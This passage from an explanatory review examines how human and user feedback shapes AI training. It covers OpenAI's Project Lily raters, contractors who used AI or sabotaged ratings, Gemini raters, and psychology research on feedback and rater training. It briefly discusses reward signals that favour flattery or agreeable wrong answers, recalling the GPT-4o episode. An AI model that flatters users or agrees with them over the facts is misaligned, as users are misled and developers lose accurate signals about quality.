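| Larger model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

Unlike the GPT-4o episode, this experiment has a proper comparison, because the same model revised the same response under both conditions. The feedback clearly helped with planted errors. The evidence that it helped with real complaints is weaker, because the AI checker's agreement with humans had a kappa of only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. A complaint like "that's wrong" may also give the checker too little information to judge the revision.

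The researchers say that some 2025 studies found such feedback noisy and hard to use, which they argue is partly due to AI judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the larger model's two revisions of a response with a planted error, one written with feedback and one without. It preferred the revision without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one with feedback 27.2% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

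That preference isn't necessarily a mistake, because both revisions often fixed the error. The researchers therefore looked only at cases where the feedback version had apparently fixed the problem and the other had not. The judge chose the fixed version in these shares of cases:

| Model that wrote the revisions | Planted errors | Real complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 54.6% | 34% |
| Smaller model | 80.9% | 54% |

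The low figures for the larger model may partly reflect errors in selecting the cases. Suppose the AI checker wrongly marked 4% of successful repairs as failures. Then in about 70 of the larger model's 205 cases with planted errors, both revisions would have worked, and the judge could reasonably prefer either. For the smaller model, the same error rate would affect only about 35 of 574 cases.

A second test avoids some of this problem by using only the smaller model's revisions, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge. Gemini chose the corrected response 87.7% of the time for errors it had fixed without help, and 72.2% of the time for errors it had fixed only with feedback. An AI rater therefore seems more likely to reject a correction when it can't find the fault itself. A developer who used such a rater to check users' corrections could discard some of the most informative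 ones.

The study shows that users' comments can produce better examples, but it did not train a model on the repaired responses. A developer would still need to compare a model trained on those responses with one trained on the same number of ordinary revisions.

### The people who rate ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI also pays people to judge ChatGPT's responses to real users. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media, describes one such project, using internal documents and an interview with someone who works with the prompts. Hundreds of contractors read users' prompts, summarise what each user wants, and then rate and critique several responses. Some tasks include a summary of the user's earlier chats, which can help a rater judge what would be useful to that person.

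Clubic's *Oui, il y a vraiment des humains chez OpenAI qui lisent vos*, a French account of the same report, describes the rating form in more detail. Contractors compare four responses and score each from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). They must note at least three points that fit or conflict with the behaviour OpenAI wants, and explain their choices in writing. People who train simulated agents tend to reward more than they punish, and the three-point rule doesn't prevent a generous rater from listing only merits.

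A rater's general leniency would cancel out if OpenAI used only the differences between her scores, because the same person scores all four responses. The documents describe what raters enter but not how OpenAI converts those entries into rewards.

Under one instruction guide, ChatGPT's style should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other instructions aim to make it less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human. For example, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, it may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...". Raters also check for patronising language and too many emojis.

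These instructions could reduce the reward for flattery, but they leave raters to decide where warmth becomes flattery. Suppose two raters who have read the guide carefully are told that a ten-year-old asked why the sky is blue. One might consider "What a clever question!" suitably warm, while the other might mark it down as flattery.

Raters in this project flag only obvious factual mistakes, according to Tom's Hardware, which infers that another team probably checks facts separately. A rater following these rules could penalise the compliment in the answer about the sky and overlook its false explanation of red sunsets. If OpenAI gave these ratings too much weight, it could improve ChatGPT's tone without making its answers more accurate.

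A reviewer also said that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. Frequent changes may be sensible when a company discovers a new problem, but they can make old and new labels conflict. Suppose a rater scores a warm response with compliments 6 and a plain one 5 in June, and the company then changes its guide to deduct two points for compliments. In July she gives the same responses 4 and 5. Using only her ranking of the responses wouldn't remove the conflict, because the ranking has reversed too. Unless developers record which guide she used, her two judgments would look like ordinary disagreement in the reward model's training data.

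This is one reviewer's account, and it does not measure how often the contradictions affected a score. Researchers could measure this by randomly giving raters either the old or the new guide and comparing their labels. They would also need to compare models trained with and without these ratings to tell whether Project Lily made ChatGPT less flattering.

### Raters who use AI or choose at random

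Some people paid for their own judgment have used an AI model instead. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on various OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. All three said reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work, must not use AI. Two said companies had dismissed people for using it. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter that mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

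Two of the three worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

When raters use AI to choose, they can add a preference to the labels that few of the human raters have. Suppose raters are evenly divided between a long answer and a short one, but 20% of them let the same chatbot choose and it picks the long answer. The long answer then gets 60% of the labels, and the score gap that best fits them rises from 0 to 0.41. Agreement among raters also rises slightly, so a check for disagreement alone would miss the problem.

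Reviewers have to rely on clues such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work to spot raters who use AI. One internal document forbids AI-detection tools because they are unreliable. It also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, since that would make cheating easier to hide. The secrecy may help catch offenders, but a wrongly suspected rater gets no feedback that would help her show the work is her own.

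A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described deliberately sabotaging the ratings, either by ignoring the responses and choosing at random or by picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters, which is probably right if there are few saboteurs. If 80% of careful raters prefer response A and one rater in a hundred always reverses their honest choice, the best-fitting reward gap falls only from 1.39 to 1.35.

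These interviews with four people show that AI use and sabotage happen, but not how common they are. One contractor said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, but didn't give a count, and the remark leaves out anyone who wasn't caught. A company could get a better estimate by mixing in pairs with an obvious right answer, although this would catch random clicking more easily than the use of a good AI model.

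### Expertise, instructions and time

Even honest raters may have to judge answers they don't understand. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, relaying a December 2024 TechCrunch report, describes a rule change for people who evaluated Google's Gemini through the contractor GlobalLogic. They could previously skip tasks that required expertise they lacked, but new guidance told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know. One rater objected that skipping was supposed to pass the task to someone better qualified.

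Google replied that raters also judge style and format, so a person without specialist knowledge can still give useful feedback. That is reasonable if Google keeps style ratings separate from accuracy ratings. If it combines them into one score and ignores the notes, a neatly formatted answer with a medical error could score well because the rater could judge only the formatting.

Google also said that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms and that it uses them in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces a similar reply the company gave to a later Guardian report on its raters. GlobalLogic declined to comment. If Google's description is accurate, poor ratings would not directly train a reward model, but they could still mislead the company about which version of a system is better, much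 as favourable user ratings misled OpenAI about GPT-4o.

Complaints about time and training extend beyond Google. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* quotes a worker who told the Guardian about "vague or incomplete instructions, minimal training, and unrealistic time limits". The SlashGear writer, who had done rating work for other companies, also found the time too short for a careful result. The Guardian interviewed people who warn others against AI, so its interviewees may have been less satisfied than most raters.

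Conditions vary between projects. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist, told Nieman Lab that her work on the rating platform Outlier was an "incredibly helpful" source of income. She mostly worked in 30-minute blocks, using a rubric to score responses in real, anonymised chats. Most projects paid $17 to $20 an hour. The reviewer on Project Lily reportedly earned over $50 an hour. Neither account shows whether better pay or longer tasks produced better labels.

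Short deadlines could do more harm than random mistakes if raters fall back on tone when they have no time to check facts. Suppose one answer is correct and the other is wrong but agrees with the user. Raters who check the facts always choose the correct answer, while 70% of those who don't check choose the agreeable one. The best-fitting scores would then depend on how many raters check:

| Raters who check the facts | Labels for the correct answer | Score gap in its favour |
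|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 0.94 |
| 30% | 51% | 0.04 |
| 20% | 44% | −0.24 |

In the last row, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher, even though no rater misclicked or disobeyed an instruction. Collecting more labels under the same deadline would make that result more certain. A company could test this effect by randomly giving some raters twice as long and comparing how often each group chooses the correct answer.

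## Research on which feedback improves people's performance

One way to get more careful labels is to give raters more time, and another is to tell them how well they are doing. Psychologists have studied this kind of feedback since the early 20th century, mostly in students and employees. It improves performance on average, but in a large minority of comparisons, people who received feedback did worse than people who received none.

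### How feedback got its good reputation

The psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the first theoretical argument for feedback in 1913 with his law of effect. If praise works like a reward and criticism like a punishment, praise should strengthen correct behaviour and criticism should weaken mistakes, so both should improve performance. In *Feedback Interventions* (1998), Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi describe how this view became an accepted principle of psychology even though the evidence was mixed from the start. Thorndike himself noted that school grades can impede learning.

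In a widely cited 1956 review, R. B. Ammons concluded that telling people how they performed increases both learning and motivation. One of his sources was work on a mechanical device that immediately showed students whether they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. Ammons reported that the device improved learning in most cases but ignored that it reduced learning in some others, including Russian vocabulary. His evidence on motivation was also weak. He pointed out that people often like to receive feedback, but they can like it without getting any better at their work.

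Kluger and DeNisi tested the accepted view on a much larger scale in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), a meta-analysis that statistically combined earlier studies. They studied feedback interventions, which are actions by an outside agent that give a person information about her task performance, such as a grade or a reviewer's comment on a label. A rater noticing her own mistake doesn't count because nobody else is involved, and "try harder" doesn't count on its own because it contains no information about how she did.

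The meta-analysis contains 607 effect sizes and 23,663 observations. It covers 131 controlled studies with 12,652 participants, according to the Center for Evidence-Based Management's *Rapid Evidence Assessment of the research literature on the effect of feedback* (2019). Each effect size, *d*, is the difference in mean performance between people who received feedback and people who did not, measured in standard deviations. The average was 0.41, which means that if performance follows a bell curve, the average person with feedback did better than about 66% of people without it.

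More than a third of the feedback interventions reduced performance. Kluger and DeNisi concluded that sampling error can't account for what they found, and a rough calculation that ignores differences in study size is consistent with that. The 607 comparisons averaged about 39 observations each, from a total of 23,663. With two groups of 19 or 20 people, the standard error of *d* is roughly 0.32, so if the true effect were 0.41 every time, about 10% of comparisons would come out negative by chance.

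They also found no evidence that telling people about their successes and telling them about their failures had different effects on average. Whether the feedback was good or bad news therefore doesn't by itself explain why some feedback helped and some did harm.

### Where feedback directs attention

In Kluger and DeNisi's explanation, feedback intervention theory, people compare what they have been told about their performance with a goal or standard, and a gap between the two gives them a reason to act. They can't attend to every gap at once, and only the gaps they attend to affect what they do. Feedback changes what they attend to, so it can improve their work or interfere with it.

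The theory sorts the things a person can attend to into three levels. The comments in this table are invented examples of what a reviewer might write to a rater.

| Level | What the rater thinks about | A comment likely to lead her there |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the task | The details of how to do it | "Check B's last sentence. It gives the wrong reason for red sunsets." |
| Motivation for the task | The gap between her results and the goal, and how hard to try | "You caught 14 of the 20 false claims. The goal is 18." |
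| The self | What the result means for her reputation or her opinion of herself | "You're one of our most gifted raters." |

According to the theory, feedback helps less as attention moves from the task to the self. A rater who is wondering whether she is still one of the gifted raters has less attention left for the next pair of responses, and pride or worry may also interfere with her work. The theory predicts this for compliments as well as insults. In the meta-analysis, feedback with praise and feedback with destructive criticism both had weaker effects on performance than feedback without such comments.

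The meta-analysis supports this explanation only indirectly, because it compared studies that used different kinds of feedback, and Kluger and DeNisi assumed that praise and harsh criticism turn attention inward. Experimenters who praised people may also have given them less information or harder tasks. Kluger and DeNisi say their 1998 account deals mostly with motivation and leaves learning aside. It is therefore more useful for explaining why a compliment might distract someone than for predicting which correction will teach them the most.

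Their main practical advice is to set a goal beforehand. Feedback is more likely to keep a person's attention on the task when it refers to a goal she already knows, and both their meta-analysis and other reviews suggest that goal-setting increases the benefit of feedback. Without a clear goal, she may pick one of her own. For example, a rater told only that she is "below average" might decide to work faster when the company wanted her to check more facts.

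The theory doesn't clearly predict whether it helps to place criticism between two compliments, as managers are often advised to do. The compliments could make the criticism less threatening and so leave more attention for the task, but they could also turn a comment about one label into a comment about the person who gave it.

### Good news and bad news

If both praise and criticism can draw attention to the self, it is less surprising that positive and negative feedback had similar effects on average. Kluger and DeNisi suggest the effects are also similar because people react in two ways at once to a gap between their result and the standard. One reaction depends on the gap's direction. The further a result is above the standard, the more pleasant it feels and the more people think about things other than the task. The other reaction depends only on the gap's size. A large gap in either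 direction increases arousal and produces more thoughts about the task.

Suppose a rater's goal is to get 80 of 100 test items right. The theory implies these reactions to three possible results:

| Result | Pleasantness, and thoughts about other things | Arousal, and thoughts about the task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Low | High |
| 80 | Medium | Low |
| 100 | High | High |

A pleasant mood and arousal might each help or hurt performance, depending on the work. Kluger and DeNisi mention that a pleasant mood may improve creativity while arousal may weaken it. They offer this as a starting point for research, and had not yet shown how the two reactions combine to change performance.

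A later randomised experiment by Dina Van Dijk and Kluger, as summarised by CEBMa, gives some support to the idea that the task matters. Positive feedback increased motivation and performance relative to negative feedback on tasks that people associate with achieving something, such as those that require creativity. It had the opposite effect on tasks that people associate with avoiding mistakes, which require vigilance and attention to detail. A meta-analysis that pooled both kinds of task could show no overall difference even if the effect was strong in each.

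Rating AI outputs can involve either kind of work. Writing an ideal answer takes some invention, while checking a medical response for errors is closer to proofreading. If the result holds for raters, encouragement would work better for writing answers and criticism for checking them. But this is a guess from one experiment about tasks in general, and many rating jobs combine both kinds of work.

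Criticism may also reduce people's interest in the work. *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Motivation* (Fong, 2014) combined 79 studies of children and adults. Compared with positive feedback, negative feedback lowered intrinsic motivation (the wish to do a task for its own sake) and people's sense of their own competence. The effect was much smaller when negative feedback was compared with neutral feedback or none.

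The choice of comparison group changes what these results imply. Suppose people rate their interest in a task at 5.0 out of 7 after no feedback, 4.8 after criticism and 5.8 after praise. Criticism then appears to lower interest by 1.0 point compared with praise but by only 0.2 compared with no feedback, because praise itself raises interest by 0.8. Fong's results have a similar pattern, which suggests that a manager who replaces praise with criticism may reduce employees' enthusiasm a good deal, while one who starts criticizing after giving no feedback may reduce it only a little.

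Research on how feedback affects employees' performance, as opposed to their motivation, is mixed. CEBMa cites randomised studies in which people who heard only about positive aspects of their work, such as strengths and accomplishments, performed significantly better four months later than people who received traditional feedback. This seems to contradict the weak results for praise in the 1996 meta-analysis. One possible reason is that people can learn what worked and should be repeated from a discussion of their accomplishments, but not from being told "you're gifted". Traditional appraisals may also differ from this positive feedback in more than tone.

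CEBMa also reports that feedback in education works better when it gives information about correct answers rather than incorrect ones. Some of that advantage could come from how many options the feedback rules out. A student who guesses on a question with four options and hears "right" knows the answer, but one who hears "wrong" still has three options left. This difference disappears when there are only two responses, because learning that A was wrong also reveals that B was right. A reviewer who marks a pairwise label wrong therefore also tells the rater which choice was correct, but not why.

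### Beginners, experts and difficult tasks

In the 1996 meta-analysis, feedback helped more when the task was objectively simple or familiar to the person doing it. Kluger and DeNisi call this ironic, since the people who probably need feedback most benefit least from the usual kind. An experienced rater can read a comment about her reputation and carry on with a routine she knows well, but a beginner has no attention to spare for such a comment while trying to remember a long guide, read two responses and check a claim.

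They compare this with social facilitation, the tendency of people to do easy tasks better and hard ones worse when someone else is present. A small 1996 experiment by B. Kairi used a task with both an easy part and a hard part. Participants saw three lights and had to touch the one furthest from the other two, either alone or with the experimenter sitting beside them. With the experimenter there, they moved their hands faster once they had decided. They also took slightly longer to decide, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows a benefit for the easy part more clearly than a cost for the hard part.

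A rating company could see a similar result if it told raters that a reviewer was watching their speed and accuracy. They might click faster without judging any better. If their accuracy fell, an average of speed and accuracy could show no effect even though both had changed.

The kind of goal also seems to matter on difficult work. CEBMa reports that feedback is most effective when goals are clear, specific and challenging but the task is not too complex. When people still need to gain knowledge or skills, learning goals tend to work better than goals about results. For a new rater, a result goal might be "agree with the expert on 90% of pairs", and a learning goal might be "find two reliable ways to check a claim about physics". Feedback on the learning goal would cover how she checked the claim as well as whether her label matched the expert's.

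In 1998 Kluger and DeNisi wrote that more specific feedback did not always lead to greater improvement in performance, and that support was inconsistent even for a compromise theory that moderate detail works best. Drawing on later randomised studies, CEBMa concludes that elaborate and specific feedback does lead to greater improvement. Both can be right if detail usually helps but can overload people on some tasks.

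More frequent feedback isn't necessarily better either. In a field experiment on customer satisfaction that CEBMa cites, employees did best when they received detailed feedback monthly instead of more often. CEBMa gives this finding one of its higher grades for strength of evidence, but it comes from a single recent experiment in one kind of job. A month would probably be too long to wait before correcting a rater who misunderstood the instructions on her first day, because she could label thousands of pairs the wrong way in that time.

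In a randomised study cited by CEBMa, employees' sense of whether feedback was fair affected how much it improved their work. CEBMa describes a process as fair when decisions are consistent, accurate and unbiased, and the people affected can respond to them. Negative appraisals were also associated with lower perceived fairness six months later, but CEBMa rates this evidence as weaker because it came from tracking employees over time without random assignment. Workers who already distrusted their manager might have received worse appraisals.

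Rating projects with contradictory guidelines or unexplained suspicions of cheating would do poorly by this standard.

### Rewards, corrections and explanations

*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), a larger and more recent meta-analysis, offers the clearest comparison between informative feedback and simple reward or punishment. The researchers searched 32 earlier meta-analyses for studies with students or teachers and collected 994 effect sizes from 435 studies and about 61,000 people. The average effect was 0.55, and 17% of effects were negative. Removing 35 extreme values reduced the average to 0.48, the figure the researchers emphasise.

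They sorted some of the studies into three groups by type of feedback. Reinforcement and punishment gave students something pleasant or unpleasant with very little information. Corrective feedback told them whether an answer was right or wrong and supplied the correct one. High-information feedback did this and also helped students monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation as they learned. In their discussion, they describe high-information feedback more broadly as helping students understand what mistakes they made, why they made them and how to avoid them.

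| Type of feedback | Effect sizes | Average *d* | 95% confidence interval | Students without it whom the average recipient would outperform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 | 59% |
| Corrective | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 | 68% |
| High-information | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 | 84% |

The last column converts each average on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. The difference between the first and last rows is large, and their confidence intervals are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

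It is harder to establish that the information caused the difference, because the three averages came from different studies. A study that gave students detailed explanations may also have used more teaching time, easier tests or more motivated teachers. The researchers assigned types to only 319 effect sizes, about a third of the total, and relied on the studies' abstracts, which may leave out much of what a teacher told the students. An experiment that randomly gave the same students either a reward or an explanation would provide better evidence of whether the information made the difference.

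The 0.24 in the first row is for reinforcement, which includes any pleasant consequence, so it doesn't measure the effect of praise alone. One of the earlier meta-analyses, for example, was about playing music to students as a reward. The comparison also doesn't separate warm comments from harsh ones, since a teacher can explain an error kindly or unkindly.

Feedback also improved motivation on average, but by less than it improved cognitive measures such as test performance (effect sizes of 0.33 and 0.51). About 21% of the effects on motivation were negative, and 86% of those came from rewards or punishments with little information. Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that feedback can harm motivation when it is uninformative, but is not inherently harmful.

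Feedback between students had a larger effect (0.85) than feedback from teachers to students (0.47) or from students to teachers (0.35). This may give companies a reason to have raters review one another, but the 0.85 comes from only eight studies, and students who comment on a classmate's work also practice judging it, which could help them as much as the comments help the classmate.

### How far to trust the averages

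Results varied widely even within one type of feedback. Wisniewski and colleagues report that, with extreme values removed, about 83% of the variation between effect sizes came from something other than sampling error. Sorting the studies by type of feedback reduced this only to 81%.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often each type of feedback does harm. For high-information feedback, the confidence interval implies a standard error of 0.084. Multiplying this by the square root of 42, the number of effect sizes, gives a total standard deviation of about 0.55. About 74% of the variance comes from differences in the true effects, so their standard deviation is roughly 0.55 × √0.74 = 0.47. The average effect of 0.99 is 2.1 standard deviations above zero, so about 2% of true effects would be negative.

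The same calculation gives about 21% for corrective feedback and 31% for reinforcement and punishment. It assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve and that all comparisons are about equally precise, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But they suggest that corrective feedback, although helpful on average, may make performance worse in a fair number of settings.

Selective publication probably inflates the averages. Researchers and journals may prefer striking results, so experiments in which feedback did nothing are less likely to be published. Studies in journals had an average effect of 0.49, compared with 0.36 in dissertations, which students normally complete whatever they find. Small journal studies also reported unusually large effects, which is a common sign of missing results, but the dissertations did not show this pattern. If studies in which feedback failed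 are missing, the reported share of negative effects is also too low.

The average effect also varied with study design. It was 0.42 in controlled experiments and 0.63 in studies that compared the same students before and after feedback. Students usually improve with practice and teaching, and a before-and-after comparison can include all of that improvement in the measured effect of feedback. Before-and-after studies supplied about a quarter of the effect sizes. This may be one reason why only 17% of effects were negative, whereas Kluger and DeNisi found that more than a third were negative in controlled studies.

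A few results are too large to believe. An earlier meta-analysis listed an effect size of 11.98 for one experiment that used music as a reward, which would put the average rewarded student about 12 standard deviations ahead. The original experiment did not report standard deviations, and Wisniewski and colleagues could not work out where the number came from.

Many studies also contribute several effect sizes, which are not independent. Suppose an experimenter gives three groups different kinds of feedback and compares all three with one control group. If the control group happens to do badly, all three kinds of feedback will look good. The 1996 meta-analysis has an average of 4.6 effect sizes per study. If effects from the same study had a correlation of 0.5, its 607 effect sizes would carry about as much information as 217 independent ones (607 / (1 + 3.6 × 0.5)).

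Wisniewski and colleagues used robust variance estimation, which accounts for this dependence when calculating the margin of error. Dependence mainly makes an average less certain. It doesn't explain why so many effects were negative and would not by itself produce a fourfold difference between simple rewards and high-information feedback.

The two meta-analyses aren't fully independent, because the newer one includes the educational studies from the older one. Both replaced more optimistic accounts. John Hattie, the third author of the 2020 paper, had earlier averaged the results of whole meta-analyses and found an effect of 0.79. That method could count the same experiment several times, and it gave small and large meta-analyses equal weight. CEBMa cites a similar figure from Hattie, 0.73, as strong evidence that feedback can have a large effect at work. The later estimates, 0.42 for controlled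 studies and 0.36 for dissertations, support a more modest claim.

The age and setting of the studies also limit the findings. Half of the effect sizes in the 2020 meta-analysis come from studies published by 1985, and only 15% come from the 15 years before the meta-analysis was published. Most involve students learning school or university material from a teacher. Unlike a student who wants to be able to solve the next problem alone, a rater may be paid by the hour to judge hundreds of chatbot responses for a company she knows little about.

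### From people to reward models

Research on attention, motivation and fairness applies to raters as it does to other workers. It gives a company some reason to comment on the label instead of the rater, to refer to a goal in the written guide and to explain why a choice was wrong. Kluger and DeNisi's advice to test feedback before assuming that it works is just as relevant, since many of the average effects hide cases where feedback failed.

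But most of this research measured performance on tasks with a known standard. A student who solves more equations has improved, whereas a rater who agrees more often with a reviewer may have learned to spot false claims or may have given up a reasonable preference for short answers because the reviewer likes long ones. Very effective feedback could therefore remove both errors and honest disagreement. A company can't tell from an effect size whether raters learned to spot errors or adopted the reviewer's preferences, unless some test items have answers that don't depend on taste.

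The part of Kluger and DeNisi's theory that concerns the self has no obvious application to reward models. Unlike people, they have no self-regard to threaten, and nothing in their training corresponds to a sense of unfair treatment. A compliment in a written critique can affect a reward model only as text that the model learns to predict or associate with a score.

Findings about the information in feedback are more likely to apply to models. People learn more from an explanation than from a reward alone, and a model might too, if its training uses the explanation. The experiments with informed critics suggest something similar, but they don't show that the effect size of 0.99 for high-information feedback in students predicts the size of any effect on a model.

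The least informative kinds of praise can be compared more exactly. In information theory, an event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, so expected events carry little and surprising ones carry a lot. Suppose a developer knows only how often each rater gives a thumbs-up:

| Share of thumbs up | Information in a thumbs-up | Information in a thumbs-down | Average per label |
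|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| 80% | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 95% | 0.07 bits | 4.32 bits | 0.29 bits |

A lenient rater approves of nearly everything, so her approval gives little information about any one response. Her rare thumbs-down is much more informative, unless it is a mistake. For a severe rater who gives a thumbs-up only 5% of the time, the thumbs-up is more informative. By this measure, criticism is not inherently more informative than praise. A rating's rarity sets only an upper limit on how informative it is, because a random click can be rare without reflecting the response's quality.

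The same arithmetic applies to a manager who praises every batch of labels. But even if constant praise gives a rater no new information, it might keep her interested in the work or distract her from it.

To test which findings about people also apply to reward models, researchers could write comments on the same mistaken labels, varying tone and detail separately. They could then give the comments to randomly chosen raters and also train reward models on them. If detail made both more accurate but tone changed only the raters' results, that would be good evidence that the findings about information apply to reward models and the findings about the self do not.

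## Experiments on training raters and giving them feedback

Research on students and employees mostly measured how well people solved problems or did their jobs. Fewer experiments have measured whether training and feedback improve judgment, which is closer to what a company needs from its raters. These experiments come from crowd work, job appraisal, medical examinations and early tests of AI assistance.

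### Feedback to crowd workers

*Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2012) tested feedback on people who wrote product reviews through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker earned $1.50 for reviewing six products they owned. Everyone got the same instructions, with examples of good and bad reviews. One group received no feedback. Another group marked each of their own reviews against a ten-item checklist. For a third group, an expert marked each review with the same checklist and added comments while the worker wrote the next one.

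The expert rated every review in all three groups from 1 to 9, without knowing which group it came from.

| | No feedback | Self-assessment | Expert feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who started | 67 | 67 | 73 |
| Workers in the analysis | 49 | 20 | 36 |
| Workers who quit before finishing | 47% | 78% | 61% |
| Average rating | 5.69 | 6.35 | 6.01 |
| Change in rating from one review to the next | −0.03 | +0.25 | +0.10 |

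Self-assessment raised ratings by about half a standard deviation and expert feedback by about a quarter, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The self-assessment checklist seems to have helped workers even though they overrated their own reviews, giving them 7.9 on average when the expert gave them 6.1. Workers revised more after expert feedback, changing 56.5% of their reviews compared with 24.8% after self-assessment.

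Feedback may have raised the average ratings partly by causing some workers to quit. Suppose half the workers write careful reviews rated 6.5 and half write careless ones rated 5.0, for an average of 5.75. If half the careless workers quit when they learn that someone will check their work, the average rises to 6.0 even though nobody has improved. Dow and colleagues raise this possibility. They also excluded workers who quit very early from the self-assessment and expert groups but not from the group without feedback, which could have widened the gap. The rise in ratings from one review to the next is better evidence of learning, but it was clear only in the self-assessment group.

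The result also depends heavily on one expert's opinion. When other crowd workers rated the same reviews, the three groups did not differ significantly. The checklist measured whether a review was useful to read (for example, whether it compared the product with others), not whether the reviewer had judged the product correctly. Raters who write critiques of AI outputs might likewise learn to write fuller comments without improving at choosing the better response.

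Expert feedback is slow to give, and the assessments in this experiment took about 60 hours. In *Crowd Coach* (2018), hundreds of Mechanical Turk workers instead used a system for coaching one another on the job. Peers are cheaper than experts but may teach a different standard. In the product-review experiment, the average crowd rating agreed only weakly with the expert's (weighted kappa of 0.20), while a professional copy editor agreed with the expert somewhat better (0.41).

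Research on the tone of crowd feedback has mostly studied feedback that crowd workers give to others. *Ask Me or Tell Me?* (2021), a paper on feedback for designers, cites a 2017 study by Crain and Bailey in which people who made creative work typically preferred positive comments but were less likely to improve their work after receiving them. While a designer can respond to criticism by changing the design, a rater told that a label was bad can only try to judge the next pair differently, and may not know how unless the comment is specific. The product-review experiment doesn't show how much specificity matters, because the expert's comments differed from self-assessment in both source and detail.

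### Practice against an expert standard

Employers have a similar problem when managers rate their staff. Across two large samples of such ratings, an average of 58% of the variation came from the idiosyncrasies of the person giving the rating. Psychologists have tried to reduce this with frame-of-reference training, which teaches everyone to use the same standard. A session can take as little as 45 minutes:

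1. The trainer defines each quality that raters will score and describes what weak, average and strong performance looks like.
2. Trainees score a practice example, usually a video of someone at work.
3. They compare their scores with one another's and with an expert score.
4. The trainer explains why the expert score is right.

A trainer could do the same with chatbot responses. The answer that tells a ten-year-old that sunsets are red because the sun cools down might get 4 out of 5 for friendliness but only 2 for accuracy. A trainee who gave it 4 for both would learn that friendliness shouldn't raise the accuracy score.

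Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared frame-of-reference training with three other methods. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated it with over four times as many studies. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, report that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by an average of *d* = 0.83 in the 1994 analysis and 0.50 in the 2012 one. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the lower figure means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones.

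The size of the benefit depends on how researchers define accuracy. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest gains on Borman's differential accuracy, which measures how well a rater's scores for different people on the same quality correlate with expert scores. A rater who scores everyone one point too low can still get a perfect correlation. This is encouraging for preference labels, which also depend on getting the order right rather than on how severe the rater is.

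However, these experiments measure accuracy by how close a trainee's scores are to those of a few experts, so trainees who learned only the experts' tastes would also count as more accurate.

One small trial suggests that the method may need to be combined with other kinds of training. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues trained 85 students and, in a separate study, 42 employees. Lessons on performance standards improved participants' knowledge of job performance, but only a programme that also taught observation and common rating errors brought their scores for an employee's main tasks closer to the experts' scores. The student groups had 15 to 19 people each, and students joined a group according to when they were free, so the groups may have differed from the start.

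### Warnings about leniency

Rater error training, which is cheaper, warns people about common faults such as giving everyone high scores or letting one good quality influence every score. It changes how people rate, but Rosales Sánchez and colleagues cite evidence that reducing these apparent errors can lower accuracy, depending on what the training emphasises. *The effects of frame-of-reference and rater error training* (1990) attributes the problem to biased response sets, which are habits of answering in a certain way regardless of what the item deserves.

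High scores are an error only if the work doesn't deserve them. Suppose experts would score five chatbot responses 5, 5, 4, 5 and 3, and a rater gives exactly those scores. Her average score is 4.4, so a reviewer warns her about leniency. She then scores the same responses 4, 5, 3, 4 and 2. Her average score falls to 3.6, and her average error rises from 0 to 0.8 points. She has also introduced a false preference, since she now scores the second response above the first and fourth, although all three are equally good.

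The reviewer wrongly judges the rater's standards by her average score without looking at the responses. A rater who gives mostly high scores may simply have received mostly good responses, which becomes more likely as models improve. Telling the rater which response she overrated, and why, avoids this mistake.

Warnings don't reliably make raters agree with one another either. *Rater Training in Medical Education*, a review of studies, describes a test in which eight surgeons scored a video of someone tying a knot. Reliability was 0.71 among those who had watched a video about rating errors and 0.80 among those who had not. With so few surgeons and such high reliability in both groups, the difference could easily be chance. The surgeons who had watched the video about errors did write more specific comments.

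### Examiners who became stricter

*Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of training for examiners who score medical students in simulated consultations. Most of the studies used frame-of-reference methods to try to align examiners' standards. Some found modest improvements in reliability or accuracy, while others found little change or stricter marking.

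In a 2008 study in the review, untrained examiners gave higher marks than examiners who had attended a half-day course. The course may have taught examiners to notice faults, or it may have made them reluctant to give high marks. The marks alone don't show which group was right.

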